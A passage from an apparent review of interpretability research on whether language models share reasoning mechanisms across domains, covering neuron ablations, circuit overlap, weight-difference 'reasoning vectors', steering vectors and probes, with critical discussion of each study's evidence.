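De Varda and colleagues have better evidence from individual problems, because they compare each model with itself. For each problem, they added up the attributions of the neurons in the numeric circuit. The total was higher on problems the model answered correctly, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. If a model hardly used the numeric circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got it wrong. If it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

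They also tested the relationship by intervention. While a model read the version with the opposite sign, they set the neurons in the numeric circuit to their activations from the original problem and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format they could test, the preference moved further on problems the model had solved than on those it had not. This relationship was much weaker for random sets of neurons with the same number in each layer as the circuit.

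This is good evidence that models reuse some machinery when the wording changes, though difficulty could explain part of the result for individual problems. Half of the problems have two numbers and half have three, and the numbers vary in length. A model may use the circuit more strongly on short sums and also solve them more often, even if the change of format makes no difference. Comparing only problems with the same number of digits, terms and carries would largely remove this effect.

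In a further check on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues found the circuit from problems written in digits that the model had answered correctly, and it predicted success in the other formats as before. A circuit found from wrong answers did not, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. That circuit was probably also less precise, because they had only 400 wrong answers, compared with 1,600 right ones. When they balanced the samples for accuracy, a circuit from any of the four formats predicted success in any other, as we would expect if all the formats use a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

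These results also suggest that a low score doesn't prove an ability is missing. A model may be able to add 44 and 22 but fail to apply that ability when the problem is written in Italian, as "quarantaquattro più ventidue". But addition is a single operation, and a narrow skill that works in several languages would produce the same results. We would need a similar experiment with, for example, deductions about contracts and chemistry to learn whether a broader ability works across subjects.

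### Attention and MLP neurons

Both attribution studies examined only MLP neurons, so they could have missed attention components that tasks share. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks both MLP neurons and attention components, treating each channel of the attention output as a neuron.

Their ranking depends on what a neuron adds to its layer's update. Suppose the running list of numbers has only two entries, and three neurons add (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2) to it. The total update is (4, 0). Along the direction of that total, the neurons contribute 3, 1 and 0. The third neuron is active, but it only cancels part of what the second one adds. A neuron ranks highly for a domain if its contribution is large and positive on average and varies little from token to token. The method needs no gradients, but it measures a neuron's contribution to its own layer's update, not its effect on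 the answer.

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on MATH-500, on the Python problems of MBPP+ and on the ordinary text of WikiText-2. They took the top 1% in each layer and divided the number of neurons in all three sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.264 for attention and 0.085 for MLPs, both far above the 0.00003 or so expected by chance. When they took the top 10%, the gap between the two was smaller, with 0.258 for attention and 0.137 for MLPs. These figures require a neuron to appear in all three sets, so we cannot compare them directly with the overlaps between pairs of tasks.

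Attention may contain more reusable neurons for routing or integrating information, while MLP neurons may respond to narrower material. If so, shared attention components might move the relevant facts into place while separate MLP neurons supply what each domain requires. However, a neuron counted as shared by all three only if it ranked highly on ordinary text. The shared attention neurons may therefore serve language in general, for example by carrying a name forward to a later sentence, and may have nothing to do with reasoning.

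Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an ablation experiment on Qwen3-4B. They ranked neurons on MBPP+, a test of Python programming, excluded those that also ranked highly on WikiText-2, and set the top 1% of the rest to zero in every layer. HumanEval+ also tests Python programming, and AMC is competition mathematics.

| Neurons disabled | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
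| None | 82.3% | 83.5% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| Programming neurons in attention | 65.9% | 80.5% | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Programming neurons in MLPs | 3.2% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 75.1% |

Disabling the MLP neurons almost eliminated correct programs but left most of the mathematics intact. Disabling the attention neurons, which were identified with a programming test, lowered the AMC score by 18.6 points and the HumanEval+ score by only 3. Programming and competition mathematics seem to share something in attention that matters less for ordinary text. This could be a component of reasoning, or something more mundane such as keeping track of symbols.

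The near-total loss in programming also needs some caution, because a single syntax error can make a program fail. In another run, Wang and colleagues skipped the comparison with ordinary text and disabled just five MLP neurons per layer. The HumanEval+ score fell to zero, but the MBPP+ score fell only to 74.3%. Both tests require short Python programs, so the model can hardly have lost its general ability to program. The same intervention raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) by 741%. With the comparison included, disabling the top 1% of MLP neurons raised it by only 2.8%, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the results in the table.

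### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

Two tasks can use different neurons and still share a mechanism in a looser sense. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* examines circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks test formal competence, such as grammar and word forms, and half test functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs, and usually make up no more than 5% of the model. The researchers verify a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from an altered input. If the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", the rest of the model receives activations from "The key on the cabinet", and the circuit should still produce "are".

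The two groups separated only when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and found that it did better on tasks in its own group. Counting shared connections gave no sign of a common grammar circuit, because circuits for formal tasks overlapped little even with one another.

These findings can both be true. For example, if two circuits with 100 connections each share 10, their Jaccard overlap is 10 / 190, or about 0.05. If those 10 connections account for most of both circuits' performance, each circuit may still perform the other's task quite well. Jaccard overlap counts every selected component equally, regardless of how much it contributes. A low overlap between the circuits for two deduction tasks would therefore not rule out a shared deductive mechanism.

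The low overlap among formal tasks seems to conflict with the 46-task results, where language tasks overlapped ten times as much with one another as with other tasks. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because many of the larger study's language tasks tested agreement. The studies also differ in their unit of analysis. Two tasks may use the same neurons inside an MLP but receive their input through different connections.

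### Ten abilities and ten benchmarks

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, come closest to testing named kinds of inference. Drawing on theories of human intelligence, they chose ten abilities:

- deductive, inductive and analogical reasoning
- quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning
- commonsense and causal reasoning
- recall of a passage in the prompt, and recall of facts from training
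- understanding how the people or things in a passage are related

Abduction is not on the list, although the questions on commonsense and causal reasoning sometimes ask for the most plausible cause of an event. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Kim and colleagues used these questions to find important weights in the MLPs, rather than neurons. For a weight θ and a loss L on the questions for one ability, the importance is

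I = |(∂L/∂θ) × θ|,

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They set the top 1.024% of MLP weights for an ability to zero and tested the model on ten ordinary benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this amounts to about 58 million weights for each ability.

Their Ability Impact Score divides the loss in accuracy by how far the original model was above chance:

AIS = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance)

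Suppose a model's accuracy on a test with four options, where chance is 25%, falls from 80% to 69% after Kim and colleagues remove the weights for induction. The score is then (80 − 69) / (80 − 25), or 0.2. A negative score means that the model did better without those weights. Scores from different benchmarks can be hard to compare because a small denominator inflates them. If the original accuracy were 32%, a loss of two points would give 2 / 7, or about 0.29.

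Kim and colleagues profiled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated key analyses on a Qwen and a Mistral model of similar size. Performance on every benchmark depended on more than one ability, and benchmarks with similar labels depended on different mixtures. Removing the weights for analogy and induction lowered performance most on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended most on the weights for factual recall and for understanding relationships, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning.

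A single ability does not easily explain these profiles, because removing different sets of weights affected the same benchmark differently. A few broad abilities could explain them, but so could many small skills. The names of the abilities are less certain, because weights that matter for the recall questions may do more than recall facts. For example, GSM8K could depend on those weights because they help the model read a long question.

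*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* warns that ablating parts of a model by setting them to zero can put it in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect that state instead of the function of the removed part. Researchers can avoid this problem for activations by substituting values from another prompt, but weights have no such substitute because they are the same for every prompt. Kim and colleagues tried ablations from 0.001% to 4.096% of the weights and chose the smallest one that had a clear effect specific to each ability, which limits general damage but doesn't rule it out.

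### Separate neurons and shared routing

These experiments suggest that MLP neurons specialise by broad domain rather than supporting one general reasoning ability. If a single small set of neurons did the reasoning for every subject, disturbing the top neurons for physical reasoning would have lowered scores in other domains by more than 4.1 points. However, attribution patching mostly misses neurons that do the same thing in both versions of a problem, and a general process such as "apply the rule to the case" might well depend on such neurons. The experiments are therefore evidence only against a general ability that depends on neurons this method can detect.

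The results do not fit the account in which each subject has its own ability either. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* groups arithmetic, logic and programming together, while *When Domains Interact* found that training on mathematics improved logic only a little. Both could be right if mathematics and logic use some of the same neurons but require different procedures. The shared neurons might also only help to produce numbers and symbols, in which case training on one subject would not necessarily improve the other.

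One plausible compromise is that tasks share routing but use separate stores of domain knowledge, and the attention results from Wang and colleagues give this some support. A direct test would select attention neurons that rank highly for mathematics, logic and law but not for ordinary text, and disable them while the model answers new kinds of question in each subject. If performance fell in all three subjects but not on simple factual questions, these neurons would be good candidates for a shared part of reasoning. Tasks might also share a pattern of activity spread thinly over many neurons, which a count of the top neurons could easily miss.

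Deduction, induction and abduction remain largely untested at the level of neurons and circuits. The 46 tasks include some of each, such as syllogisms, number sequences and a question about what Ali wants if he goes to the gym every day. But the kind of inference is tied to the domain, because all the syllogisms are formal and the question about Ali's goal is social. Testing all three kinds of inference in every domain would show whether neurons group by kind of inference or by domain.

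The attribution studies also don't test long reasoning, because their models answer immediately after the prompt. A model that has to produce 101 straight away never writes down an intermediate result, corrects a mistake or abandons an approach. Wang and colleagues included long solutions, averaging about 1,400 tokens on MATH-500, but they judged the effect of ablation by final scores and changes in word prediction. To find out whether different subjects share neurons for checking or backtracking, researchers would have to compare activations at the points where those steps occur.

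## Reasoning added through weight changes and steering vectors

Researchers can also do the reverse of an ablation by adding what one model gained from reasoning training to a model without that training, then measuring which tasks improve. A general ability should help across many subjects and formats, while a task-specific skill should help only on tasks closely related to the one it came from.

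Researchers can try to add reasoning to a model by changing its weights or its activations. A higher score after either change may mean that the model gained an ability it lacked, began using one it already had, or merely writes differently, for example by giving answers that are longer or easier to mark.

### Subtracting one model from another

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, started from two public versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K had produced one, and reinforcement learning on the same problems had produced the other. They subtracted the weights of the first from those of the second:

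v = θ_RL − θ_SFT

They called v a reasoning vector and added it to the official instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model of the same size:

θ_new = θ_target + αv

Suppose one weight is 0.50 after fine-tuning and 0.53 after reinforcement learning. The vector's entry for that weight is 0.03, so with α = 1, a weight of 0.47 in the target model becomes 0.50. The models must have the same layout and vocabulary, and should preferably share a common ancestor. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to merge their three specialist models.

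The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both models learned from GSM8K and leave only what reinforcement learning added. This works if reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. But parts of the description suggest that the two models started from the same weights θ₀ and trained separately. In that case

v = (θ₀ + Δ_RL) − (θ₀ + Δ_SFT) = Δ_RL − Δ_SFT,

and adding v also applies the reverse of fine-tuning to a model that never had it. Some of the effect could then come from moving away from the style of GSM8K's example solutions.

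Adding arbitrary numbers to billions of weights would normally ruin a model. To explain why this addition does not, Zbeeb and colleagues appeal to linear mode connectivity, an observed regularity about models A and B fine-tuned from the same start. Any mixture of their weights usually has a loss L not much above that of the worse model:

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) ≤ max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε, for λ between 0 and 1.

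This covers only mixtures of A and B. Adding the vector to the target gives a different point, so only experiments can show whether the addition is safe and useful.

The table shows the percentage correct. HumanEval tests programming, SciQ consists of multiple-choice science questions, and BIG-Bench Hard here means five tasks, including logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. The prompt is "Think step by step".

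| Test | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: vector | 1.5B: vector and prompt | 7B: original | 7B: vector | 7B: vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The headline gains for the 1.5B model are 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. These are for the vector and the prompt together, measured against the original model without the prompt. The vector alone gives 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points. There is no result for the original model with the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the headline gains the prompt alone would have produced.

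Even the 10.2-point gain may have little to do with reasoning. Three of the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing on those three alone would give an average score of about 11% across all five. A model that scores 6.7% is therefore probably giving many answers that the marking program cannot read. The 7B model started well above that level and gained only 0.9 points.

A comparison with another study raises the same doubt about GSM8K. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 82.0% for the same unmodified 7B model on the English part of MGSM, whose questions come from GSM8K. Zbeeb and colleagues measured 55.3% before adding the vector and 60.3% with both the vector and the prompt. Their set-up therefore seems to miss much of what the original model can do, and a change that only made its answers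 more readable could easily add a few points.

Each figure also comes from a single run, and 2.2 points on HumanEval is fewer than four of its 164 problems. Still, chance alone doesn't explain the full results very well, because the vector alone raised nine of the ten scores, which also include a stricter version of HumanEval.

When Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the vector from the 1.5B model, its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%, even with the prompt. They describe addition and subtraction as symmetric, but this loss is more than four times the gain from adding the vector without the prompt. A random change to the weights might also do more harm than good. To show that the loss is specific to this vector, they would need to subtract random vectors of the same size, distributed over the layers in the same way.

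They also tested transfer between programming and mathematics. A vector from reinforcement learning on programming raised GSM8K by 2.1 points, and the mathematics vector raised HumanEval by 1.8. These small gains are consistent with a shared ability, but also with a shared habit of finishing answers properly. The 1.5B model kept an advantage of 2.6 to 3.7 points when they added irrelevant numbers to the problems, shuffled the sentences or made the calculations harder. This is some evidence against memorised solutions, but all three variants have the same answer format as the original.

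The sample solutions are less encouraging. In one problem, 240 applicants fail the second stage of a selection process, and a fraction of them may submit a portfolio. The model with the vector instead takes the fraction of 360, the number who passed, but Zbeeb and colleagues present its final answer as correct. The model with the vector subtracted makes the same kind of mistake with a different wrong number.

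### Moving only a few channels

If an ability occupies a small part of a model, it should be possible to move that part alone. Jin and colleagues tried this with channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a component such as an MLP or an attention step outputs, together with the row of weights that produces it. They gave the same text to two related models and measured how much each channel i differed on average:

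dᵢ = average of |aᵢ(donor) − aᵢ(target)| over all answer tokens

They then chose the channels with the largest differences and moved their weights part of the way towards the donor's:

θᵢ(new) = θᵢ(target) + λ(θᵢ(donor) − θᵢ(target))

The target was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is strong at mathematics in English and Chinese but poor at science in other languages. The donor was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of nine languages, including Arabic and Swahili, Jin and colleagues took the top 1% of channels on science questions. Together these channels contain 4.73% of the model's weights.

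With λ = 0.4, the average science score rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, while the average mathematics score fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. The donor scored 25.5% in science, so the transfer closed 28% of the gap. DARE, an alternative method that copies a random selection of weights and scales them up to compensate, reached 13.2% in science. Choosing channels by their activations therefore seems to have helped.

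However, the science test was a translated version of GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, so even the donor scored at about chance. The rise from 12.3% to 16.0% may only mean that the model gave a readable answer more often. Brief fine-tuning after the transfer brought science to 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning without a transfer, but both scores are below chance. The experiment can't establish that any scientific reasoning moved from one model to the other.

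The locations of the channels are more informative. The next table shows how many of the top 1% of channels are the same for two kinds of text.

| Two kinds of text | Channels in common |
|---|---|
| English mathematics and English science | 67.6% |
| Arabic mathematics and Arabic science | 80.9% |
| English mathematics and Arabic mathematics | 25.3% |
| English science and Arabic science | 26.5% |

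Random sets would share 1% of their channels. All four figures are far above that, but the channels clearly group more by language than by subject. The reasoning in a mathematics problem stays the same in translation, so most of these channels probably have more to do with reading and writing a language than with reasoning. A channel may also differ between the models just because it received different inputs from earlier layers. Only about 4 to 6% of the selected channels were among those whose own weights differed most between the two models.

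A second experiment gives weaker evidence that selecting channels matters. Jin and colleagues combined three Llama-2 models that specialised in mathematics, science and programming. Their method averaged 41.8% across the three subjects, compared with 41.6% for adding up the models' weight changes without selecting channels. In science, the combined model scored 24.3%, below the science specialist's 28.1%.

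### Steering a behaviour

A steering vector leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. The usual way to find one is to compare average activations. If D₊ is a set of passages that show some behaviour and D is the whole collection, then at a chosen layer

u = mean activation over D₊ − mean activation over D.

Suppose activations have only two entries. The average activation over passages where a model backtracks is (5, 4), and the overall average is (3, 4), so the difference is u = (2, 0). Researchers often rescale u to the length of the overall average, which is 5 here, so u becomes (5, 0). Adding the rescaled vector to an activation of (1, 6) gives (6, 6) and should make backtracking more likely, while subtracting it gives (−4, 6) and should make backtracking less likely.

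*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The models were distilled, meaning they had learned to imitate the long solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from syllogisms to creative problem-solving, and GPT-4o labelled each passage in the models' solutions. Attribution patching then helped identify the layer where each vector affected the next token most.

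On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples made those behaviours more frequent, and subtracting them made the behaviours less frequent. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, and most other pairs were less similar. The results suggest that each behaviour can be controlled separately across varied tasks. But the experiment measured only how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers improved, and a model that backtracks more may be abandoning good approaches.

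Venhoff and colleagues also did not steer deduction, the behaviour of most interest here, because they considered it fundamental to any language model and because ordinary and distilled models devoted similar shares of their text to it. Their labels might not have isolated deduction well anyway. In a riddle about something with cities but no houses, GPT-4o labelled "What about the second part: 'forests, but no trees'?" as deduction, although the sentence only repeats the question.

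### A base model with borrowed timing

In a second study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can make a base model solve problems like its reasoning-trained descendant, which they call a thinking model. They hypothesized that the base model can already carry out each kind of reasoning step, and that further training mainly teaches it when to use each one.

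They first sorted the thinking model's steps into categories they hadn't chosen themselves. They averaged the activations over each sentence of its solutions to questions in many subjects, then trained small sparse autoencoders that describe each sentence with up to three features from a list of 5 to 15. OpenAI's o4-mini named the features, giving categories such as "algebraic manipulation steps", "answer declarations" and "problem decomposition". A person who independently labelled 15 categories agreed fully with o4-mini's names for eight and partly with six more.

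These categories are of mixed kinds, and one list includes "legal findings and conclusions", which is more a subject than a kind of inference. The directions behind the categories were also nearly parallel, so Venhoff and colleagues had a language model judge from the descriptions whether the categories were distinct. When they repeated the training from five random starting points, 93% of the features matched across runs, but this check is weaker because directions that similar would match fairly easily.

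For each category, they then trained a vector to steer the base model. They ran the base model on solutions written by the thinking model, found the places where the base model would have chosen a different next token, and adjusted the vectors to make the thinking model's token more probable there. The resulting hybrid model writes as follows:

1. The base model and the thinking model both read the text so far and pick a next token.
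2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine a category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength chosen by a small extra network, and the base model picks again.

Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

R = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

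They tested nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models, all from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained with reinforcement learning, four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained both ways. The scores in the table are for MATH-500, except in the last column, which averages R over MATH-500, GSM8K and another set of competition problems.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | R on MATH-500 | Average R |
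|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
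| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 20% |

The average is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The abstract gives 11% for imitation, but that seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches new kinds of steps.

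The contrast is large, and at 32 billion weights it appears between pairs with the same base model. But the conclusion about reinforcement learning is strongest for the small models. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrids of ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B recovered only about half to three fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from an ability that the base models lack, or from something that 15 or fewer vectors cannot capture.

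The low figures for imitation also have more than one possible explanation. In the R1-Distill-14B pair, 82% of the interventions on MATH-500 were in the category "problem restatement" and 17% in "metacognitive markers". A hybrid steered mainly toward restating the question is unlikely to match the thinking model. The low figures may therefore reflect a poor set of categories rather than an ability missing from the base model, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors could be the problem.

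### How much the thinking model contributes

In the hybrid, the thinking model processes every token and determines where and how to intervene, so the base model is not reasoning alone. Venhoff and colleagues replaced some of these choices with random ones for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Version of the hybrid | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete | About 77% |
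| Right places, random category | 20–28% |
| Random places | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |
| Right places and categories, random directions | −28% (1.5B), −13% (32B) |

The trained directions matter, since random ones made the base model worse. But most of the recovery disappeared when the thinking model no longer chose the category, even with the trained directions in place. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the base model can carry out many useful steps when its activations are steered, and it also shows that the model is far from organising those steps by itself.

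Venhoff and colleagues argue that the vectors cannot simply pass on answers, because the hybrid has so few of them and steers only 5 to 12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs. A vector for "performing calculations" cannot contain the number 17. However, a disagreement between the models is a hint that the base model is about to make a mistake. If the thinking model flags 50 tokens in a 500-token solution, the choice of which 50 could in principle carry more than 200 bits, far more than it takes to specify most numerical answers.

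One of their examples illustrates the ambiguity. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gets the correct answer, 17. No category vector contains these three numbers, so the base model must have been able to produce them. But the thinking model may have interrupted the base model whenever it was about to write something less promising.

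An experiment could separate these effects by having the thinking model flag disagreements as before and the base model write its own second choice at each one, without steering. If this closed most of the gap, error detection would explain the result better than a repertoire of steps.

Part of the gap may also come from the difference in prompts. The thinking models' prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models' prompt was only the question followed by "A:". On GSM8K, the 32B base model scored 69.5%, below the 14B model's 77.3% and the 7B model's 71.5%. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so its score probably reflects how it handled the bare prompt. In the smallest ORZ pair, "answer declarations" made up 32% of the interventions on GSM8K, which also suggests that some interventions helped the model present an answer.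 Testing the base model with its best prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

### A backtracking vector from a base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one behaviour, backtracking, in one of the same pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version R1-Distill-8B. They had the distilled model write solutions to 300 problems and located the sentences where it backtracked. They ran the same text through the base model and computed a steering vector from its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those sentences. The text has not yet changed direction at that point, so the vector could capture what leads to backtracking.

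When Ward and colleagues added this vector to the distilled model, it used words such as "wait" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had a similar effect, and the two vectors were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Apparently, the base model's activations contain a signal, perhaps something like "this approach looks doubtful", and further training taught the model to act on it.

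This result qualifies the idea that base models already know how to reason. The base model here had a useful representation but lacked the response to it. The hybrid built from the same pair recovered essentially none of the gap, which is consistent with this interpretation. In this pair, imitation seems to have added new mechanisms that use signals the base model already had.

Simpler explanations do not account well for the effect in the distilled model. The vector does not directly raise the probability of "wait", and vectors from deductive passages or from the opening of a solution had far weaker effects. Random noise noticeably increased the use of "wait", though, possibly because a disturbed model has more to correct. The vector's direction was also present throughout the text, including many places without backtracking, so it is at most one of several triggers.

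Ward and colleagues measured backtracking rather crudely, by counting "wait" and "hmm". They judged about 83% of the sentences found this way to be real backtracking. A base model that changed course with "Let's try another way" would score zero, so the base model's apparent lack of response may partly be a difference in vocabulary. They also did not test whether the extra backtracking led to better answers.

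### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Averaging activations finds a direction associated with a behaviour, but that direction may not be the one that most improves the answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They kept every weight fixed and learned one vector per layer, which the model adds to that layer's activations at every token. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors contain about 100,000 numbers in total, compared with more than seven billion weights in the model. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

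| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sampling tokens at random by their probabilities | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector, at layer 14 | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Sinii and colleagues sampled at random when they tested the trained versions, so the first row is the direct comparison. By that comparison, the vectors account for 96 to 97% of the gain from training all the weights. Each vector is the same for every problem and every token, so it cannot contain a method for solving equations and can only change how the existing weights respond. This is good evidence that the original models could already do most of what reinforcement learning made them do on these tests.

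Reinforcement learning may have helped partly by making the models' outputs less random. As the second row shows, always choosing the most probable token, without any training, produces about a third of the improvement in the Qwen model and about two thirds in the Llama model.

The vector at the last layer has an even simpler effect. By itself it closed about half of the gap in the Qwen model, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word, as in "To find the speed, we first ...". When Sinii and colleagues left out the vector and put "To" at the start of the answer, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. A researcher who saw only the higher scores might have called the last-layer vector a reasoning component.

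The vector at the second-to-last layer also makes "To" more likely, along with words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin a Python comment. It acts mainly through the final MLP and leaves the attention pattern almost unchanged. The vectors in the middle layers help most and are the hardest to explain. As their effects pass through the model, they become nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own vectors, so the middle vectors are not early versions of the later ones. Their benefit may well not come from making a particular opening word more likely.

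Sinii and colleagues then moved complete sets of vectors between related models. The next table gives the receiving model's gain as a share of the gain it gets from its own vectors.

| Vectors from → to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruction-trained | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-trained → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
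| Mathematics → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Mathematics → instruction-trained | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |
| Instruction-trained → mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |

In all three families, vectors trained on the base model worked better in the instruction-trained model than vectors trained on the instruction-trained model did in the base model. Instruction training seems to preserve what the base model's vectors act on and to add features that the base model lacks. The negative value shows that related models can still respond very differently. All the tests were in mathematics, so they measured transfer between models, not between subjects. A preference for opening with "To" might also transfer between related models, so it is important to test the same opening word in each receiving model.

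### Adding, triggering or restyling

Each reading of these results needs its own control. The next table assumes that an addition has raised the score of some receiving model.

| Reading | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It added an ability | Select problems that the unmodified model never solves in several hundred attempts with its best prompt | The addition makes the model solve many of them |
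| It triggered an ability | Give the unmodified model good prompts and many attempts | The model already solves most of the newly solved problems some of the time |
| It changed style or length | Equalise answer length, mark leniently, and supply only the opening words | The gain largely disappears |

All three also need the usual comparison with random additions, which Venhoff and colleagues and Ward and colleagues include for their steering vectors. This comparison matters more for weight changes, because a reasoning vector has as many entries as the model has weights. Unlike a fixed steering vector, it could contain a new procedure, but it also has many more ways to change the output's length, format and vocabulary at once.

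On present evidence, triggering best explains much of what reinforcement learning adds in mathematics, and changes of style explain a further part that is hard to measure. The choice of model limits how far this conclusion generalizes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave the clearest results with trained vectors, also improved a lot after training with random rewards, so it may have an unusual amount of mathematical ability that a trigger can bring out. Imitation probably adds something new, at least in the smaller distilled models. The weight-transfer experiments do not yet distinguish among the three readings.

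The steering experiments provide little evidence about whether what is triggered is a *shared* ability. Those that measured accuracy used only mathematics, and the one with tasks in ten categories measured only behaviour. The same vector should also help a model work out who is liable under a contract if mathematics training triggers a general capacity for deduction, but not if it triggers a habit of setting out equations.

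Trained steering vectors are unusually well suited to testing whether deduction and induction are separate meta-abilities, because they are small and leave every weight unchanged. A researcher could train one set of vectors on deduction in several subjects, a second on induction in the same subjects, and a third with rewards for format alone, then test all three on both kinds of inference in subjects not used in training. If each of the first two sets helped mainly with its own kind of inference, that would favour separate meta-abilities. A single general ability would be more likely if both sets produced equal gains on both kinds, well above those from the format vectors.

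## Directions, subspaces and sparse features shared between tasks

Besides adding steering vectors, researchers can look for directions that a model already uses and check whether the same ones appear in different tasks. This could reveal sharing that is spread across too many neurons to be detected by counting the most important ones.

### Testing a probe on another task

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that reads some property from an activation h. It computes

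p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. Researchers adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for activations with the property and close to 0 for the others. Suppose activations have two entries, and a model reading arguments about bus timetables produces (3, 1) for valid arguments and (1, 1) for invalid ones. A probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

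Researchers test for sharing by applying the same probe, without retraining, to another task, such as judging arguments about contracts. If valid contract arguments also have a larger first entry, the probe still works, but if their validity affects only the second entry, it does no better than chance. Researchers usually measure the probe's performance with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

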